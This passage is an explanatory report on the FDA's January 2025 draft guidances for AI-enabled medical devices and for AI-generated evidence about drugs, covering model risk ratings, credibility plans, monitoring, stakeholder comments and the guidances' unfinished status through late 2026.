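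In the completed example card, the company trained its Disease X software on patients from two hospital networks and tested it on patients from five health systems. The software detected 84% of patients with the disease and correctly cleared 83% of those without it. According to the accompanying summary, if 200 of 1,000 patients had the disease, the software would detect 168 of them and wrongly flag 136 of the other 800. Performance in patients under 40 is uncertain, according to the card, because they made up only 10% of the patients.

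The fictitious company does more monitoring than a 510(k) submission normally requires. It runs a one-month trial at each site before full use and recalculates performance every six months. If performance falls outside the expected range, the software e-mails the site and the company. Companies may reasonably take this as a hint that reviewers favor such monitoring.

The FDA uses "transparency" to mean giving people information they can understand and act on when they need it. More information is not always better, since a visual explanation of a model's output, for example, may increase users' confidence and still mislead them. Companies should therefore test such features on the people who will use them. The FDA also warns that if a device carries a significant clinical risk for some patients, telling users about the risk may not be enough to keep those patients safe.

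The FDA defines AI bias as a tendency to produce incorrect results in a systematic but sometimes unforeseeable way. To address it, the agency mainly recommends representative data, independent testing and reporting results by subgroup, and it wants companies to apply these measures from the design stage onwards. It acknowledges that bias may be difficult to eliminate completely.

### Questions for commenters and early reactions

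In its Federal Register notice, the FDA invited comments until 7 April 2025. It asked how well the recommendations fit the AI lifecycle, whether the documentation would be adequate for emerging technology such as generative AI, whether the approach to monitoring was right, and what information users should receive, including through the model card.

The draft guidance probably addresses generative AI only in part. Its advice on independent test data, usability and monitoring applies to any model, but it has no section on generative AI. Its standard measures of accuracy suit devices that give a yes-or-no answer or a score better than those that write free text. It includes no method for measuring hallucinations, which the Digital Health Advisory Committee had discussed two months earlier.

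Lawyers who advise device companies focused on the paperwork required for submissions. According to the FDA Law Blog's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient*, the agency had previously said little about what an original submission for an AI device should contain, and long requests for more information during review had surprised companies. The draft calls for a great deal of information, but reviewers were already demanding some of it late in the process. A company that knows the questions in advance can collect the data while its study is still running. Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations* (2025) likewise treated the draft as an addition to earlier, less formal recommendations.

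*FDA Unveils Draft Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Werner, 2025) reports that commenters also wanted clearer criteria for when a change to an algorithm needs a new submission. The draft does little to clarify this. It refers companies to existing guidances on device changes and encourages them to consider a PCCP. A company without a PCCP still has to judge whether retraining a model "could significantly affect" safety or effectiveness.

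Monitoring will likely remain the hardest point to agree on. Device companies have opposed new requirements, and the draft is closer to their position than to that of patients because it lets most 510(k) applicants decide whether to submit a monitoring plan. People who want the FDA to ask for more could also point to the optional model card and the small subgroups.

### Still waiting for a final version

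The FDA's device center, CDRH, missed its fiscal 2024 deadline for the draft and moved it to the next year's "A-list" of top priorities, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025).

The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* then moved the final version down to the B-list, which is for documents the center will publish if it has the resources. MedTech Dive (2026) reported that staff cuts in 2025 had affected the center's experts in AI and digital health, although some later got their jobs back. The only final guidance on AI that the center issued after Trump took office in 2025 was the one on change control plans. Michelle Tarver, the center's director, said in 2026 that the agency was reviewing comments on the lifecycle draft and still planned to finish it.

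On 1 October 2026, with the lifecycle guidance still a draft almost 21 months after publication, the FDA moved the final version back to its top priorities, this time for fiscal year 2027, which ends in September 2027. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that the agency also planned a draft on generative AI over the same period. McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Reveals AI Development Cheat Sheet via Draft Guidances* suggested comparing the draft lifecycle guidance with the final text to see whether the new administration treats AI differently. The passages on race, ethnicity and sex would be an obvious place to start that comparison.

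Meanwhile, the FDA has reduced the number of products that need a submission. In January 2026, without advance notice, it revised its guidances on wellness products and clinical decision-support software. MedTech Dive reported that the changes exempted some wellness features and decision-support tools from device regulation. Makers of those products would not have to follow the lifecycle recommendations even if the FDA could make them binding.

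## The January 2025 draft guidance on AI-produced evidence about drugs

On 7 January 2025, the same day as the device draft, the FDA issued draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about drugs. It was the agency's first guidance on AI in drug development, as Serebrov reported in *US FDA issues first AI guidance for drug development* (2025). Covington's *10 Practical Takeaways From FDA’s Biopharma AI Guidance* (2025) says drug companies had until then received only limited direction on what the FDA expected of their models. CDER led the work with help from six other parts of the agency.

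### Which uses of AI the draft covers

The draft applies when a company uses an AI model to produce information that supports a decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. "Drug" here includes biological products and animal drugs. The decision may be the FDA's, such as whether to approve the drug, or the company's own under FDA rules, such as whether to release a batch. The FDA's examples of such uses of AI include replacing some animal tests, predicting how a drug moves through the body, measuring outcomes in a trial, processing reports of side effects and choosing manufacturing conditions.

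The draft does not cover drug discovery. It also excludes uses that only make a company more efficient, such as allocating staff or drafting a submission, as long as they do not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. The draft would therefore not apply to a chatbot used to edit the prose of a trial report, but it would apply to one used to determine which participants had a side effect. Nor does the draft cover the FDA's own use of AI tools.

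The FDA proposes seven steps:

1. Define the question of interest, meaning the specific question or decision the model addresses.
2. Define the context of use, which is the model's role and scope in answering that question.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Write a plan for establishing the model's credibility in that context.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
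7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

Credibility means evidence-based trust in how a model performs in a particular context of use. A company therefore cannot establish that a model is credible in general, and evidence that is strong enough for one question may be too weak for another.

### How the FDA grades model risk

Model risk is the possibility that a model's output leads to a wrong and harmful decision. Its two components are model influence, which is how much the output counts relative to the other evidence on the question, and decision consequence, which is the severity and probability of harm from a wrong answer. The company rates the two separately and combines them in a matrix, where the risk rises with either.

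The first three steps draw on ASME V&V 40, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' standard for judging computer models of medical devices. The society wrote it for physics-based models, such as a simulation of the stress on an implant. Because AI models learn from data instead, the FDA borrowed only the standard's high-level concepts and added its own recommendations on training and test data.

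The FDA works through two hypothetical examples. In the first, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction. Every participant in earlier trials stayed under observation for 24 hours after dosing, and the data showed that some were at low risk. In a new trial, the company wants to use a model to predict each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and lab values, and to send low-risk participants home. The company would base that decision only on the model, so the model's influence is high. The consequence of a wrong decision is also high, because a participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction where proper treatment is unavailable.

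Drug B is an injectable drug in multidose vials. The manufacturer wants an AI system to check the fill level of every vial from images. A wrong volume could cause medication errors, so the consequence of an incorrect decision is high. But staff also measure a representative sample from each batch before release, which keeps the model's influence low.

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | Who can safely go home after dosing? | Do the vials hold the specified volume? |
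| Other evidence | None | Measured samples from each batch |
| Model influence | High | Low |
| Decision consequence | High | High |
| Model risk | High | Medium |

Drug B's manufacturer has lowered the risk rating by measuring samples, without improving its model. If it stopped, the model alone would decide which vials to release, and the risk would presumably be high, as for Drug A. The consequence would stay the same, because the FDA judges it by the decision, not by how the company uses the model. Drug A's developer could likewise have a physician check each low-risk prediction against a separate blood test before anyone goes home. That should reduce the model's influence and might lower the risk to medium, though the FDA does not analyze this variation.

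How much the extra evidence helps depends on its quality. If 1% of the vials in a large batch are underfilled and staff measure 50, there is about a 60% chance that the sample contains no underfilled vials. Sampling is good at catching a fault that affects a whole batch but poor at catching scattered ones. The FDA gives no formula for such differences and leaves the rating to the judgment of experts at the company and the agency.

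### What goes into a credibility plan

The higher the risk, the more evidence the FDA expects and the stricter the standard the model should meet. The agency may request minimal information for some low-risk models, and everything on its list plus additional information for high-risk ones.

The plan should describe the model's inputs, outputs and architecture, and explain why the company chose that approach. It should also say where the training and tuning data came from, who or what labeled them, and whether they are fit for use. Data are fit for use if they are relevant, with enough representative patients or production data, and reliable, meaning accurate, complete and traceable. The plan should describe the training method and any precautions against overfitting, in which a model learns patterns in its training data that do not hold elsewhere. As with devices, it should identify the dataset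 used to train any pre-trained model.

Test data should be independent of the development data, for instance by coming from a different clinical trial, health system or production batch. The FDA will consider some overlap if the company justifies it. The test data should also resemble the data the model will be used on, because data drift could reduce its accuracy. Drug A's model, for example, could be less accurate if the new trial enrolled older people than the earlier ones.

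Every performance estimate should have a confidence interval. If Drug A's model labels 300 test participants as low risk and none of them has the reaction, the true rate among such participants could still be up to about 1%, at 95% confidence. It is a medical judgment whether one life-threatening reaction in every 100 participants sent home is acceptable, and the draft sets no threshold.

If a person will review the model's output, the company should test the person and the model together. A doctor may catch the model's mistakes, but may also overrule it when it is right.

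### Judging the result

The company then carries out the plan, preferably after discussing it with the FDA, and writes a credibility assessment report. Depending on what it has agreed with the FDA, the company may include the report in a submission or a meeting package, or keep it on file for inspectors.

Either the company or the FDA may conclude that the evidence is too weak for the level of risk. The company then has five options:

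- add other kinds of evidence, so that the model has less influence on the answer;
- assess the model more rigorously, or add development data;
- introduce controls that reduce the risk;
- change the modeling approach;
- treat the model as inadequate, and reject or revise its context of use.

### Upkeep in manufacturing and early talks

Most AI evidence about drugs comes from a model's output at a single point in time, but a model in a factory may run for years while the equipment and raw materials around it change. Some models also adapt by themselves, so the FDA tells companies to expect changes that nobody made deliberately.

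Manufacturers should monitor such a model's performance and assess changes through their existing quality system. After a significant change, they may need to retrain and retest the model and notify the FDA. They would keep the detailed maintenance plan in the factory's quality records and include a summary in the marketing application. They can also use tools from ICH Q12, an international guideline, to agree with the FDA in advance on which changes they can make without a submission first. This resembles the change control plan for devices.

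The FDA "strongly encourages" companies to discuss their models early, in a formal meeting or through specialized programs, such as those for trial design and manufacturing technology. For a first discussion, a company needs the results of steps 1 to 3 and an outline of the tests it proposes. It can then find out whether the FDA agrees with its risk rating before paying for the evidence.

Companies that monitor the side effects of drugs already on sale generally keep the records of their procedures themselves and show them to the FDA on request, so they may complete all seven steps without consulting the agency. In its Federal Register notice, the FDA asked whether separate guidance on using AI for this monitoring would help.

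### What commenters supported and disputed

The comment period ended on 7 April 2025, although the FDA continued to accept late comments. Gabriel Innes of CDER summarized the response at a public workshop in October. According to the slides in the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative's *Artificial Intelligence in Drug & Biological Product Development* (2025), 98 commenters made 1,455 separate comments. Of the commenters, 54 were regulated companies or their trade associations, ten were patient, consumer or other nonprofit groups, and only two were health professionals or hospitals. Almost a third of the comments concerned the seven steps.

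The risk-based design had broad support. *Stakeholders seek clarity in FDA’s AI in regulatory decision-making draft guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the drug industry's lobby group, PhRMA, agreed with it. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy, which had convened an expert workshop on the subject for the FDA in 2022, said that academics and practitioners had received the draft well. Most of the criticism concerned how the design would work in practice.

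**Scope.** PhRMA and BIO, the biotechnology lobby group, liked the exclusions. PhRMA also asked the FDA to state that it has no authority over the excluded models, define "model", and explain how it would evaluate systems that combine several models. Innes's October slides still excluded drug discovery but added "except in very specific situations", which may make companies less certain about what is excluded.

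Several commenters objected that the draft has no specific advice on generative AI. The draft covers AI in general, including generative models, but like the device draft, it mainly lists performance measures that do not suit free text.

Both of the FDA's examples stop after step 3, before the company has to produce any evidence. The agency explains in the draft that the right tests depend on details of a development program that a hypothetical example cannot capture. Kyle Dolinsky, a lawyer interviewed in Troutman Pepper Locke's *Navigating FDA's 2025 AI Guidance* (2025), partly agreed, because a guidance with too many examples loses its value as general advice. Still, a company with a high-risk model mainly needs to know how much evidence is enough, which the examples don't show. Innes told the workshop that the FDA intended to add more examples and more on managing models after deployment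 to the final version, according to Clinical Trial Vanguard's *AI at the Crossroads*.

The Critical Path Institute, a nonprofit that works on drug development methods, asked the FDA to clarify the risk-rating matrix. Duke-Margolis pointed out that the draft's examples cover risk to patients but not risk to the information behind a regulatory decision. A model that misreads scans in a trial might harm no participants but still lead the FDA to approve a drug that does not work. The FDA's definition of model risk seems broad enough to include this case, but another example would make this clear.

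BIO asked the FDA to say explicitly that companies need not submit plans or reports for models with little or no risk. In the draft, the FDA says only that it may request minimal information for some of these models. An exemption would save work for companies and the FDA. But if companies rated their own models and submitted nothing for the low-risk ones, the FDA might never see a risk rating that was too low.

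**Disclosure.** Many drug companies, especially smaller ones, buy their models from vendors. Dolinsky thought some of the FDA's expectations would be "difficult if not impossible" for these companies to meet, because they may not have trained the model and may be unable to alter it. They are still responsible to the FDA for the model. BIO asked for a way to give the FDA the information it needs while protecting vendors' secrets. In August 2026, the FDA suggested confidential filings for this purpose for generative AI devices, but it has not yet offered them for drugs.

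Duke-Margolis wanted more public disclosure. It asked the FDA to explain how a drug's label should tell doctors and patients that the company used AI in its clinical studies, and whether this poses any risk to patients.

PhRMA and BIO asked at which step a company should approach the FDA and through which program. At the workshop, an FDA speaker described plans for multidisciplinary teams that would give companies faster feedback.

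### Still a draft in late 2026

The administration changed 13 days after the FDA issued the draft. The new administration revoked Executive Order 14110, which the FDA had cited for its definition of AI, but this made little practical difference because the order had taken the definition from a statute. In August 2025, Dolinsky expected the new administration to make minor changes to the draft at most, because it helps companies use AI and does not prohibit anything.

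On 14 January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published ten joint principles for using AI to produce evidence about drugs, after several months of work together, according to McMullen (2026), of the FDA's China office. Al-Faruque (2026), in *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*, lists them. Companies should:

- design AI around ethical and human-centered values;
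- match validation and oversight to the risk;
- follow the relevant legal, scientific and technical standards;
- define a clear context of use;
- involve experts from several disciplines;
- document and govern their data;
- follow good practice in model design and software engineering;
- assess performance according to risk;
- manage the model throughout its life;
- present essential information in plain language.

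Several of these principles repeat the draft's main ideas. The principles are not binding, and McGuireWoods, a law firm, told clients that they are not formal guidance but signal what both regulators may issue later. They partly meet BIO's request that the FDA coordinate with foreign regulators, but they are too general to settle the disputes over examples and vendors' secrets.

RAPS's *FDA’s CDER agenda includes new guidance* reported that CDER had added a guidance on AI and quality in drug manufacturing to its 2026 agenda. In April 2026 the FDA asked for ideas on a pilot program to test how AI could improve early-phase trials. Companies and academics replied that the agency should first clarify the pilot's objectives and set specific measures of success, according to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*.

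The FDA also lost several leaders who had worked on AI. By July 2026, Commissioner Marty Makary had stepped down, and chief AI officer Jeremy Walsh and acting chief information officer Sridhar Mantha had left. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that acting commissioner Kyle Diamantas still called AI a top priority. Tala Fakhouri, who had been CDER's contact for the draft in January 2025, said it was unclear who was now leading the agency-wide work.

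The departures may affect the draft less than the FDA's internal tools. Makary's best-known AI project was Elsa, a language model that helps staff write and summarize reports. The draft is handled by policy staff in CDER. According to Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (2026), those staff now use AI to sort public comments on guidance documents.

Even so, there was no sign of a final version by early December 2026, 23 months after the FDA published the draft. HHS's database had still listed the document as a draft in July. An FDA speaker had said at the October 2025 workshop that the agency's usual three to four years for publishing guidance would not work for AI. pharmaphorum's *Regulating AI* expects the guidance to be final, or close to it, in 2027 or 2028.
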